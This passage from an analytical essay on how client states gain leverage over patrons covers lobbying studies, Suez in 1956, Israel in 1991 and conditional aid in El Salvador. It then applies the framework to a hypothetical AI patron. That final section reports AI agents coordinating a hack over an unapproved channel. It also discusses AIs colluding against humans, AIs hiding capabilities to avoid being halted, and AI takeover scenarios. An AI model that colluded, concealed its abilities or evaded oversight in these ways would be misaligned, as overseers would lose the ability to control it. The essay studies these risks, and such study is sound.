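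Biden was holding back weapons from Israel, a client that Congress wanted to arm. Shapiro notes that the Senate had just passed an aid bill for Israel by 79 votes to 18, and that the House then passed a bill to force Biden to send the arms. Biden may have given way to Congress, but he had also supported Israel for fifty years and may never have wanted to press it very hard.

Netanyahu also tried to influence Trump through Trump's circle and party in 2026. Al-Monitor's *'All we can do is wait'* (2026) quotes an associate as saying that Netanyahu was calling people around Trump several times a day and using Israel's Republican supporters to press for new strikes on Iran. Trump refused within a month.

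### What the lobbying records show

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who lobby in the United States for foreign governments to report their fees and whom they met. Economists have used these reports to test whether the lobbying works.

*Can Poor Countries Lobby for More US Bilateral Aid?* (Montes-Rojas 2013) compares lobbying fees with American aid to 141 countries from 1997 to 2009. A country that doubled its lobbying spending could expect about 3 per cent more aid the next year and 5 per cent more in the long run, because one year's aid tends to carry over into the next. The immediate effect was half as large with controls for trade, natural disasters and voting with the United States at the United Nations. Past aid did not predict later lobbying, which makes it less likely that the aid caused the lobbying.

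Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan (2024), in *Foreign Influence in US Politics*, counted meetings instead of money, using data on more than 180,000 meetings with members of Congress and 45,000 with federal agencies from 2000 to 2018. They compared each country with itself over time and removed trends common to all countries. When a country's meetings with legislators doubled, it tended to receive about 9 per cent more aid, or 7 per cent after further controls. When its meetings with an agency doubled, it tended to receive 23 per cent more aid from that agency, or 18 per cent after further controls.

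Meetings with legislators had no clear effect on whether a country received any aid, but almost every country received some. The larger figures for agencies may be misleading, because officials who already plan to spend more in a country have more reason to meet its representatives. The sums are also modest. The median country in this sample received about $16 million a year, so a 9 per cent increase would be less than $1.5 million.

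Deaths of members of Congress allow a better test of whether connections matter, because lobbying does not affect when they happen. Grotteria and colleagues used these deaths to study state and local subsidies to foreign companies. When a legislator died, companies from countries whose lobbyists had met him became 5 percentage points less likely to receive subsidies in his area than companies from countries without that connection, and the amounts fell by 70 per cent. This is good evidence that connections matter, but it concerns factories in a legislator's own district, and he has far less control over military aid.

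Lobbying may also affect what the patron's officials say about a client. *Nudging the Needle* (Pevehouse and Vabulas 2019) found that countries that lobbied more between 1976 and 2012 received more favorable human rights reports from the State Department. These reports were also more favorable than Amnesty International's on the same countries, so real improvements in human rights probably do not explain the result.

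Helping a client state can also hurt a politician at home. In *Sleeping with the enemy?*, Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2026) studied 17 episodes of bad news about foreign countries, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the case of Saudi Arabia. Members of Congress who had been close to the country's lobbyists lost donations from their own districts, relative to other members, and became less willing than others to praise the country. The lobbyists shifted their in-person meetings to members with weaker ties but kept in touch with their closer contacts by telephone and email, so a scandal damages a client's access less than one might expect.

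These studies cannot settle the argument about Israel because diplomats doing their official work do not have to register, and neither do Americans who lobby for a foreign country on their own initiative. Pevehouse and Vabulas also exclude ethnic lobbies of American voters from their definition of foreign lobbying.

### Clients with few friends

Resnick's *Allies of Convenience* (2019) finds that clients with few friends in Washington can get better terms than popular ones. American presidents bargained weakly with China over its missile sales, with Pakistan over its nuclear programme and with Iraq over its support for terrorism, though all three were unpopular autocracies. They bargained hard, and successfully, with Britain during the Korean War. These cases suggest that lobbying is not the main source of leverage, since it should have favoured Britain.

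He argues that presidents who want to work with an unpopular regime have to win support for it at home, so they describe it as better than it is. They then cannot threaten it over its misconduct without admitting that their critics were right. From 1985, for example, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Reagan certified this to keep the aid flowing, which made it awkward for him to complain about how close Pakistan was to having one.

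This also limits Schelling's point that a negotiator gains from having his hands tied. In his study of Iraq in the 1980s, Resnick tested whether tight limits on presidents at home help them bargain abroad, and found that the limits had hurt their bargaining. The two views are compatible. Nixon could use Congress's impatience against Thieu because everyone could see it, but a president who is hiding a client's conduct from Congress cannot threaten the client with what Congress would do if it knew.

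One weakness of Resnick's comparison is that Washington urgently wanted these autocracies' help against the Soviet Union or Iran, and that need alone could explain its leniency. Britain in 1950, by contrast, depended heavily on American money and protection. Still, his cases show that domestic politics can help a client that has hardly any lobby.

### Patrons with closed politics

Shapiro finds it hard to imagine the president of Belarus defying Vladimir Putin in public the way American allies defy US presidents. Clients of the Soviet Union had no independent legislature, competing party or free press in Moscow to turn to, so Ulbricht had to persuade Khrushchev directly.

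Clients could still gain some influence inside Soviet politics. The Soviet armed forces had their own interests, and Egypt could offer the navy ports in the Mediterranean. Sadat expelled most Soviet military advisers in 1972 but let the navy stay, and Moscow later sent him more arms. Rivalry among Soviet leaders could also help a client. The East German leader Walter Ulbricht was in a weak position in June 1953, and the arrest of Khrushchev's rival Beria helped him stay in power. Neither case is well documented from inside the Soviet government, and there may have been others not yet known from the archives.

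China's politics are similarly closed. In 2013 Deng Yuwen, an editor at a Communist Party journal, wrote in the *Financial Times* that Beijing should abandon North Korea, and lost his post. Pyongyang has nobody like Knowland to speak for it in China's legislature. But China's leaders can support an unpopular client without defending it to voters, so they have less need to flatter it.

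## How do patrons restrain their clients?

A patron usually wants its client to survive but also to stop doing something, such as attacking a neighbour or building a bomb. Because it wants the client to survive, it can't do most of what it would do to an enemy. Pressman observes in *Warring Friends*, a study of how allies restrain each other, that a state may coerce an ally but will almost never threaten it with military action. The American plan to arrest South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, was a rare exception, and it was never carried out.

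### The tools

| Tool | How it restrains the client | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional aid | The client gets money or arms only if it does what the patron asked | The client doubts that the patron will stop paying |
| Control of ammunition, fuel or command | The client cannot fight for long without the patron's supplies or consent | The client has stockpiles or can win quickly |
| Treaty limits | The patron promises help only against an unprovoked attack | The client expects a rescue anyway |
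| Strategic ambiguity | The client cannot be sure of help if it starts a fight | The enemy has the same doubt |
| Side payments | The patron makes holding back more attractive | The client has a reason to threaten again |
| Public rebuke | The client's leader looks isolated at home | The client ignores it and the patron looks weak |
| Threatened abandonment | The client risks losing all protection | The patron would lose too much by leaving |
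| Removal of the leader | A more cooperative successor takes over | The successor is weaker, as in Saigon after 1963 |

A patron gives up little by using treaty limits and ambiguity until there is a crisis. Walldorf (2024), in *Israeli actions have the cover of ‘moral hazard’*, argues that a little ambiguity would strengthen American pressure on Israel. He also cites Saudi Arabia, which in the 2010s widened its war in Yemen using American support meant to protect it from Iran.

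A patron can restrain a client faster by controlling its supplies. According to Duck of Minerva's *Unmanageable ally?* (2026), during the war of October 1973 Kissinger managed the flow of American arms to Israel to limit what it could do to Egypt, which pushed both sides towards a ceasefire. Israel was using up weapons quickly and had no other supplier as large. In June 1967 it had won in six days, too soon for a cut in supplies to matter.

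Expressing anger publicly is easier for a patron but less reliable. On 19 June 2026, as American and Iranian negotiators were about to meet in Switzerland, Israeli jets struck Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Iran stayed away from the talks. Duck of Minerva reports that Trump made his anger public, but Israel kept bombing Lebanon.

### Pressman's argument

Pressman argues that a powerful ally has to use its resources to restrain a client, but often relies on persuasion alone. It is likely to use them if the client has not deceived it, its own leaders agree, and restraint serves its highest security goals. It may also have to use resources to provide an alternative to whatever it wants the client to give up. Some scholars think the stronger ally gets its way, and others think shared norms and institutions let the weaker one prevail, but Pressman thinks neither view explains why restraint works in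 some disputes and fails in others.

One scholar counts an attempt at restraint as a success if the client drops the policy, modifies it or accepts a substitute. By this standard, American efforts to restrain Israel succeeded in 1973, 1977 and 1991. They failed over Israel's nuclear programme under Kennedy, and before the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon.

Baldwin would have distrusted this explanation because a lack of will is hard to disprove. Pressman partly avoids this problem by naming conditions that a historian can check. But "highest security goals" is vague, and someone who knows that Washington held back may too easily conclude that the goal at stake wasn't among its highest.

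The stronger ally can also give way to the weaker one. In 1954 the United States was willing to rescue the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam only if Britain joined in. Britain refused, and the garrison fell.

### Suez, 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that he opposed using force, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed an association of countries that used the canal. Neither man said what consequences Britain would face if it invaded. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, came back from Washington in September believing that Eisenhower would not stand in the way. In October, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, and Britain and France would then intervene on the pretext of separating the armies. They hid the plan from the Americans,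 who were about to hold a presidential election.

British and French troops landed on 5 November, and Washington responded with economic pressure. Britain was losing dollar reserves as investors sold the pound, and it was short of oil because Egypt had blocked the canal. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund or to send emergency oil until Britain agreed to leave. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and promised in early December to withdraw. Within days the Fund approved credit worth about $1.3 billion. France had arranged its own credit in October and was less exposed to this pressure, but it couldn't continue the operation without the British.

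The case fits Pressman well, since the Americans failed to restrain Britain by persuasion while they were uninformed but succeeded once they used pressure. It also supports Baldwin, because their leverage came from Britain's need for dollars, not from their far larger arsenal. But Eden was also under pressure from a Soviet threat to intervene, condemnation of the invasion by most of the United Nations, and divisions in his own cabinet.

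### Israel in 1991

Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, hoping to provoke a response that would drive the Arab states out of the American coalition. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, did not retaliate. Washington had refused to give Israeli pilots the electronic codes that would let coalition aircraft recognise them as friendly, so an Israeli raid would have risked a clash with American planes.

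The Bush administration also provided a substitute for Israeli action. It sent Patriot missile batteries with American crews, and it sent aircraft and commandos to hunt for the missile launchers in western Iraq. These measures did little military good. The Patriots probably intercepted few warheads, and a postwar American survey found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. But the American effort gave Shamir an argument against ministers who wanted to strike. After the war, Congress gave Israel $650 million in emergency aid.

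Pressman counts the US effort to keep Israel out of the 1991 Gulf War as a success, and all his conditions for successful restraint were present. But the case was easier than it looks, because Iraq's missiles killed few people directly and Shamir had his own doubts about a raid. A chemical warhead might have ended his restraint whatever Washington did. Israel received weapons and money for staying out, so the episode could also be an example of a client's leverage.

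### The loan guarantees

In September 1991 Israel asked the United States to guarantee $10 billion in loans to house immigrants from the Soviet Union. Bush asked Congress to wait 120 days and then made the guarantees depend on a freeze in settlement building in the territories Israel had occupied since 1967. Shamir refused. He lost the June 1992 election to Yitzhak Rabin, who cancelled many planned homes in the settlements. Bush agreed to the guarantees that August.

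The dispute falls outside Pressman's definition because settlements are not a military policy, but it is a good test of his idea. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, agreed and were ready to withhold something Israel badly wanted, but they did not change Shamir's mind. The policy changed because Israeli voters voted out his government, and nobody can say how much the dispute contributed to that. Several small right-wing parties fell short of the threshold for seats, and the votes they wasted may have mattered as much. Rabin let builders finish about 11,000 homes already under way, and the settler population kept growing.

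### Aid before or after

Conditionality means giving aid only after, or only if, the client does what the patron asked. Inducement means giving aid first in the hope that the client will then cooperate. Suppose an aid package is worth 50 to a client's ruler, and he would lose 20 by making the reform the patron wants. If the aid comes first, he ends up with 50 if he does nothing and 30 if he reforms, so he does nothing. If it comes only after the reform, he ends up with 30 if he reforms and nothing if he doesn't, so he reforms.

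The client's leader may doubt that the patron will withhold the aid. If *q* is the probability he assigns to the patron withholding it, refusing to reform is worth 50(1 − *q*) to him. He reforms only if *q* is at least 40 per cent. If the reform would cost him 60, perhaps because it would make a coup more likely, no condition on this aid will persuade him to reform.

Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, compared inducements and conditions in El Salvador, where an American-backed government fought left-wing rebels from 1979 to 1992. He used declassified messages between senior American officials to identify 16 episodes in which Washington tried to change Salvadoran policy. Inducements brought limited or short-lived cooperation, while conditions led reluctant parts of the elite to accept land reform, peace talks and the prosecution of death-squad leaders. In a 2016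 interview with Good Authority, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*, Ladwig describes how Vice-President Bush secretly delivered an ultimatum on reform in late 1983. Political reform followed, and José Napoleón Duarte won the 1984 election.

Ladwig's later book added the Philippines (1946–54) and South Vietnam (1955–63), bringing the total to 26 episodes in which the client resisted an American demand. According to a 2018 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, clients almost always complied when Washington attached conditions, and never when it only offered inducements.

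The finding is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the lopsided score suggests. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, points out that only three of the 16 Salvadoran episodes were inducements. The episodes also weren't independent, since a bluff in one year made the next threat harder to believe. The two methods overlapped as well. Late in the war, Washington put conditions on military aid while continuing economic aid, then restored the military aid after the rebels shot down an American helicopter in 1991. The Salvadoran army took the restored aid as encouragement and cracked down so hard that it endangered the peace talks.

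In *The forgotten front*, a review of the book, Fair (2019) objects that Ladwig never says which other wars he could have chosen. China is an obvious candidate, since Marshall cut off arms shipments to Chiang in 1946 and Chiang did not change course. Officials may also attach conditions mostly when they expect them to work, which would raise the success rate regardless of how effective conditions are.

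Compliance does not always produce good results. In 1984, under American conditions, El Salvador adopted austerity measures that thousands of people protested in the streets, and Ucko notes that its economy grew by only 1 per cent between then and 1989. Fair asks whether some clients were right that the reforms would bring them down. Diem may have been right about this.

### What local allies actually did

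The political scientist Barbara Elias studied wars in which the patron's own army did much of the fighting. *Coercing an Ally* (Porter, 2019) reports that she chose nine campaigns since 1945 in which a foreign power lost at least a thousand soldiers. For five of them, she collected 460 specific requests from government documents and recorded whether the local government complied. Those five were the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and India's intervention in Sri Lanka.

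In the last chapter of *Why Allies Rebel*, Elias (2020) found that local allies complied with about a third of their patrons' requests, partly complied with another third and ignored the rest. The proportions were similar across the wars in the study, although the patrons included a communist dictatorship and two democracies.

Elias's explanation starts from what the patron could do alone. If both sides want a road cleared and the patron's army can clear it, the client has a reason to leave the work to the patron. If only the patron wants something done but could do it alone, the client tends to join in, because otherwise it loses control over how it is done. Her earlier dissertation, *The Critical Ally*, sets out this logic. A review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) calls the second situation the only one in which the patron has significant leverage. The 106 American requests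 in Elias's chapter *The USA in Iraq* include action against corruption and sectarianism, which no foreign army can carry out for a government.

Elias argues in *Local Partners Are Not Proxies* (Irregular Warfare Initiative) that local allies often defied Washington even when their interests matched, because they could benefit without doing the work themselves. This challenges the common advice to choose partners who want the same things.

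Elias's one-third success rate and Ladwig's near-perfect one differ less than they seem to. Most of Ladwig's successes had an explicit penalty behind them, while Elias counted all requests, including many that carried no penalty. The patrons Elias studied also had armies in the client's country, which made their threats to leave less credible. Another problem is that the coding counts a request to fill in a form as much as a request to dismiss a corrupt general.

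Elias also found that clients' compliance had little effect on who won. The intervening armies did not always give good advice, and Sri Lanka's government was strong enough to both resist India's demands and fight the insurgents.

### Why patrons still pay first

Conditions work best when the patron can do without the client. *Smart Conditions* (Dalton 2016) sorts past cases by how much each side had to lose. In 2007 Britain had little at stake in Sierra Leone, while Sierra Leone had a lot to lose and changed its behaviour. In El Salvador both sides were vulnerable and the results were mixed. In Egypt in 2011–13, the United States had a lot to lose and Egypt had little. When Washington suspended part of its aid after the 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had already promised Egypt about $12 billion, roughly eight times annual US aid.

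Fear that someone else will step in is therefore sometimes reasonable, but it also leads officials to believe that generosity gives them influence. The Biden administration publicly insisted that its support for Israel during the war in Gaza, a policy known as the "bear hug", let it restrain the Israelis. Miller doubts that it worked, since the administration got little of what it said it wanted.

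The people who run aid programmes have their own reasons to avoid attaching conditions to aid. In *The Cult of the Persuasive*, Metz (2023) writes that an adviser can escalate from teaching a foreign army to persuading it, attaching conditions, and finally commanding it. American advisers rarely go beyond persuasion, even when their counterparts sell equipment or promote officers for loyalty. Metz interviewed more than a hundred American advisers and retired Iraqi generals about the effort to build Iraq's army from 2003 to 2011. She concludes that conditions threaten the US Army's main priorities in such missions, which are to protect its combat role, keep its routines running and keep civilians out of its business. So the army teaches its advisers that rapport works and that pressure backfires.

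Metz argues that advisers see what the client is doing every day and report it, despite the usual excuse that they can't. They can also adjust the amount and kind of help, so they don't have to choose between full support and abandonment. Her account rests mainly on one war, though, and presidents who feared losing Iraq would probably have avoided imposing hard conditions even with a different army.

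Threats to withdraw troops are even harder to use. In *Phantom empire*, written for a think tank that favours fewer American commitments, Hanania (2021) argues that Washington gets little influence from its 225,000 military and civilian defence personnel abroad because its leaders plainly want them to stay. South Korea, for example, let the Chinese company Huawei supply its mobile networks despite American objections. Trump's open dislike of keeping troops there gave him somewhat more leverage, and Seoul agreed to pay a larger share of the cost.

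Hanania's argument goes too far for the 1970s, when the threat of losing American protection helped stop South Korea's nuclear programme. Hanania describes a patron whose officials have come to treat a deployment as good in itself. Such a patron can recover its leverage only if it is willing to withdraw its forces.

### When the aid ends

On 3 November 2026, the morning of the midterm elections, Trump said that he and Netanyahu had agreed months earlier to end American military aid to Israel by the end of the year (Al-Monitor, *Trump says US will stop $4 billion military aid to Israel*, 2026; ABC News, *Trump says US will end military aid to Israel*, 2026). His officials were negotiating a different policy. The current agreement provides $3.8 billion a year until 2028. The Times of Israel's *Trump says US to end $4 billion in annual military aid* (2026) reports that the news surprised Israel's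 finance and defence ministries.

Ten days later three American and Israeli officials said that aid would continue in the coming years, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump admin aims to maintain Israel aid in coming years* (2026). Israel has already signed contracts with American arms makers that rely on the money, and breaking them would cost American taxpayers. Secretary of State Rubio said that Trump wanted the financing to end "as soon as possible" (JNS's *Huckabee*). On 24 November the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said he was "not certain" that the financing would end this year, because Congress had already allocated the funds (The Straits Times' *US envoy ‘not certain’ military aid to Israel will end this year*, 2026).

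The more likely outcome is a gradual end to US military aid to Israel. The New Arab's *Trump to halve US military aid to Israel over five years*, citing the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, describes a draft under which Israel would receive $3.3 billion a year for five years after 2028 and then nothing, with more money for joint missile defence. Some members of Congress oppose the cut because arms makers in their states would lose business. A patron has trouble threatening to stop aid when its own manufacturers depend on it.

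Netanyahu had been asking for an end to American aid, and said in January that he hoped to achieve it within a decade. Emerson would expect a weaker party that wants more freedom to reduce its need for the stronger one. Cook (2026) notes in *Donald Trump announces end to Israel payments as Americans head to polls* that ending the aid could reduce American control over Israeli military operations.

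Washington may lose little leverage if the aid ends, because it seldom used the aid to restrain Israel. *Duck of Minerva* argues that the long-term agreement turned conditional aid into a commitment that Congress and presidents honoured whatever Israel did, so Israel could defy Washington with little consequence. Without the aid, Israel would still depend on the United States for aircraft, heavy bombs and interceptors, though its own industry could fill part of the gap. It would also still need the American veto in the UN Security Council, which *Duck of Minerva* suggests may be the stronger lever.

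A patron that has already stopped both aid and arms sales can no longer threaten to withdraw them, as the United States found with Pakistan. After cutting off aid in 1990, Washington also refused to deliver F-16s that Pakistan had paid for. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and the release of the aircraft if it did not test its own. Pakistan tested within three weeks, though it might have done so even if it had still been receiving American arms.

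## What could human clients withhold from an AI patron?

American presidents found it hard to restrain South Korea or Israel because they wanted both countries to survive. An AI patron, meaning a hypothetical AI system that pursues its own goals and that groups of people depend on for security or resources, might not be constrained in this way. No such system exists, so the evidence consists of formal models, arguments about where AI is heading, and analogies with states.

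Changing sides, collapse, reckless action, and control of a base or weapon are four of the methods clients have used on states, and all four depend on what the patron needs. An AI system could have needs in this sense without having feelings, as long as it acts as if it has a goal and others can help or hinder it.

### What each threat requires

The conditions below are inferences from the cases of states.

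| Threat | When it would work on an AI patron | What the patron would really need |
|---|---|---|
| Changing sides | A rival would accept the client, and the patron would lose by it | The client's land, power stations or chip factories, or to keep a rival from getting them |
| Collapse | The client's fall would cost the patron more than a rescue, and a rescue would work | Whatever the client produces |
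| Reckless action | The client can do damage that the patron cannot cheaply prevent or repair | Nothing, except to avoid the damage |
| Control of a base or weapon | The patron can neither seize it nor replace it | The base or weapon |

None of these conditions is about humans themselves. Cold War patrons needed people because people controlled the other things the patrons wanted. The United States wanted a runway at Keflavik and had to deal with Icelanders because they governed the land around it. An AI patron with enough robots might be able to use a place without the consent of anyone who lived there.

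The threat of collapse would probably weaken more than other kinds of client leverage. Diem could ignore American advice partly because Washington did not want to run South Vietnam itself. An AI patron that could copy itself might staff a whole government at little cost, and would then have less reason to rescue a bad client government.

Reckless action is the most robust of the four sources of leverage, because a client needs only the ability to do harm, as Rhee showed in 1953. People who had nothing left to sell to an AI could still threaten its data centres or electricity supply, until it learned to protect that infrastructure.

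### When an AI no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human participation. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so most firms have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

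If AI systems did most of this work, a strike would cost an employer little and automated police would have no reason to disobey. A government might also use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They expect voting and consumer boycotts to weaken too, but think it would matter more if people lost the influence they have because their work is needed. They think people underrate this influence because they have never had to live without it.

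This process could happen without an AI patron. Each company or ministry might adopt AI because its competitors had, and people could grow richer for a while as their influence declined. Governments might protect incomes by sharing the profits of AI, but that would make citizens clients of the state and give it economic leverage over them.

In the bargaining example from the beginning, the client got 70 of the 100 when the patron would lose 40 if the client left, and 30 when the patron could keep 40 without it. If an AI patron can produce the whole 100 alone, there is no gain to split and the client gets nothing, however capable and determined it is.

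Human clients can end up with a loss even after they reach an agreement. Suppose the AI outbids people for land and energy, so that without an agreement people would be 20 worse off than before. If the AI could get 100 alone, it would get 110 under an agreement, and people would accept a loss of 10. This is the main point of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026). A bargain protects each side only from doing worse than it would without an agreement, so it can be peaceful and voluntary and still leave people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

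Mohseni models people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and γ the fraction that people could destroy if talks failed. An AI that does not care about people will agree only to leave them a share smaller than

1 − θ + γ

The AI would give up at most a share 1 − θ + γ of the resources, where 1 − θ is the share of its output that depends on people and γ is the share they could destroy. Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 60 per cent of its output alone, it would give up as much as 40 per cent of the resources even if people could do no damage, which is more than enough. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, it would give up only 10 per cent, and people would have to be able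 to destroy more than 15 per cent of its output to get the rest. That gets harder as the AI grows, because damage equal to 15 per cent of its output today would equal only 1.5 per cent after a tenfold increase.

Even the larger share is only a maximum. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it pays people just enough to keep them working or what they would have had without a deal, whichever is more.

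Mohseni's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or if new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI's dependence on people need not end.

An AI that needs nothing from people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI took nothing from them, but expects an AI with an open-ended goal to find a use for almost any land or energy. An AI with a modest goal would be much easier to live beside, but it would be a poor patron because it would have no reason to protect anyone.

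### Which people would have the leverage?

Humanity is unlikely to bargain as one client. An AI that needs technicians does not need all of them, and if several similar groups can supply what it wants, they will undercut each other. In Mohseni's model, each such group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. Cold War clients rarely had this problem because they were selling their location. Portugal, for example, had no competitor with similar islands in the middle of the Atlantic.

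Human clients could probably withhold access to advanced chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that run them. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than before until the AI is almost independent. The rest of the population falls behind much earlier unless the AI cares about them. They would then be clients of the small group, and their prospects would depend on how it treats them.

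Emerson's remedy of joining together might help, since a coalition controlling the whole supply of chips could hold out for more. But each member would be tempted to make a separate deal, and an AI patron would have good reason to offer one.

### Would rival AIs compete for human clients?

With two AI patrons, people might be able to threaten to leave one for the other. As with North Korea, the threat would work only if the patrons were real rivals and each wanted the client. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on the risks of advanced AI, expects the rivalry to fail. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he argues that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People could not take part, he says, because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code and so could not check what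 any of them would do.

This argument assumes that the AIs can trust each other, which is not obvious. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict and failure to coordinate alongside collusion as the three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. Its risk factors include unequal information and problems of commitment and trust. An AI that showed a rival its code might expose its weaknesses, and the rival would have to verify that this code was the one actually running. An AI that expected to become stronger might also break the agreement later, and its rival could foresee this. These are inferences from how states behave, and superintelligent systems might find solutions that states have not.

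*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legally recognised companies run by AI systems, gives another reason to expect division among AIs. Companies that profited from trade would have their own interest in stopping rogue AIs that threatened it.

The best-known evidence of AI systems working together involves agents from a single company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that large numbers of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days on a message board nobody had approved. The incident makes it hard to assume that separating AI agents will keep them from cooperating, but it provides little evidence about whether systems that different companies have trained to pursue opposing goals would cooperate. A human client could gain nothing by moving between copies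 that share a goal and can coordinate, because they are closer to one patron than to several.

Distrust between AIs would not be enough to help people. In Mohseni's model, AIs that compete for human partners bid the human share up to 1 − θ, where θ is the share of its output that an AI could produce alone. If each could produce 90 per cent alone, competition could win people at most 10 per cent. Moscow had no reason to offer North Korea much more than Beijing could, and two AIs that hardly needed people would have little reason to offer them anything.

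AI patrons could also be rivals in general and still cooperate against a client. Moscow and Beijing sent a joint delegation to make Kim Il Sung back down in 1956, a few years before their open quarrel. Their later rivalry protected him, so cooperation between AI patrons would not have to be permanent either. But its length would matter a great deal, because people might lose their remaining leverage before it ended.

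### Trading with AI systems

Some researchers hope that people can make themselves worth keeping through trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from a game in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

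A promise never to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A court could, however, enforce a small contract, such as one to exchange a vaccine for some computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such exchange is worth 3 to both sides, and that an attack ends all further exchanges. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

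Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade ends for some other reason, and they understate the problem when they say that giving less weight to the future would generally just require more rounds. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each round that trade will stop, each side can expect only about 3,000 from trade, however many rounds are possible, and attacking yields more. Trade is the better choice only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent. These figures are invented, but an AI that expected soon to outgrow its need for people would have a similar reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein do accept that cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last, by the same logic as in Selten's chain-store paradox.

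Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on people staying useful after AI surpasses them at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, by which a busy lawyer may hire an accountant even if the lawyer is better at accounts. Suppose an AI wants only to find prime numbers and is short of chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not use up chips and their work would free computing time for its search. But if the AI were short of energy, which people need to live, it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, so a more capable AI could be safer to deal with.

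Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something. To stay as well off as before, they must add more than it takes to support them at that standard. Salib and Goldstein disagree with Mohseni less than this exchange suggests, because they concede that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade, though they expect that point to be further off.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that the destruction war causes is a reason for peace. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would gain by avoiding war and splitting the 20 per cent it would destroy. People could give the AI more to lose by preparing to destroy whatever it wanted if they were losing. The paper mentions an automatic system for this, modelled on one that Russia built to launch its nuclear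 weapons if its leaders were dead. The threat would be believable because, as with Schelling's failing governments, nobody would have to choose to carry it out. But the system might go off by accident, and a strong AI would have a reason to disable it first.

### Could people keep their promises?

Other proposals concern AI systems that are still weak. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) suggest paying AIs that have their own goals to admit this and to help stop more dangerous later systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says the payment could be money or computing power. An AI able to take over would probably refuse, or demand a large share of control over the future. A weaker one might accept for lack of a better option.

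In these deals the AI resembles a client that can withhold only its cooperation, and the developer resembles the patron. The AI has good reason to doubt that it will receive its reward. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that such systems are vulnerable to deception because people control much of what they see and remember. The more an AI doubts a promise, the more people have to offer. If it would cooperate for a guaranteed reward of 10 but thought there was only a 25 per cent chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to promise 40.

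Even an honest negotiator may be unable to keep a promise if others can overrule it, as Congress did with Nixon's promise to Thieu. A company's promise to an AI could fail in the same way if the company changed owners or a government seized the money. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* accepts that credibility is a serious obstacle but considers it more manageable than earlier writers did. It favours deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term, so that neither has to rely on distant promises.

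The harder promise is the one the AI would have to keep after it became the patron. Mohseni shows that people who can still halt the development of more capable AI will do so if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain by continuing. A binding commitment would avoid this, and people would get the best terms while they could still halt development. Rhee was in a similar position before the armistice, when his ability to disrupt it won him the offer of a treaty. But an AI that expected people to halt it for being too capable would have a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its intentions, so people could miss the time when their leverage was greatest. Any commitment they did secure would have to restrain an AI that might later be able to outwit its enforcers.

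## Would reputation, persuasion and divided politics sway an AI patron?

A client can also win because of how its patron makes decisions. Officials may neglect a dispute, a president may worry about looking weak, or a legislature may vote for aid that the president wanted to withhold. Some of this would happen to any patron that deals repeatedly with the same clients, and some comes from human minds and institutions.

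| How the client gains | What would affect any patron | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce attention | Money, arms and computing time are limited, so clients' requests compete | A few senior officials can follow only a few problems at once |
| Fear for its reputation | Other clients and rivals may learn from how it treats one of them | Leaders dislike looking weak, some more than others |
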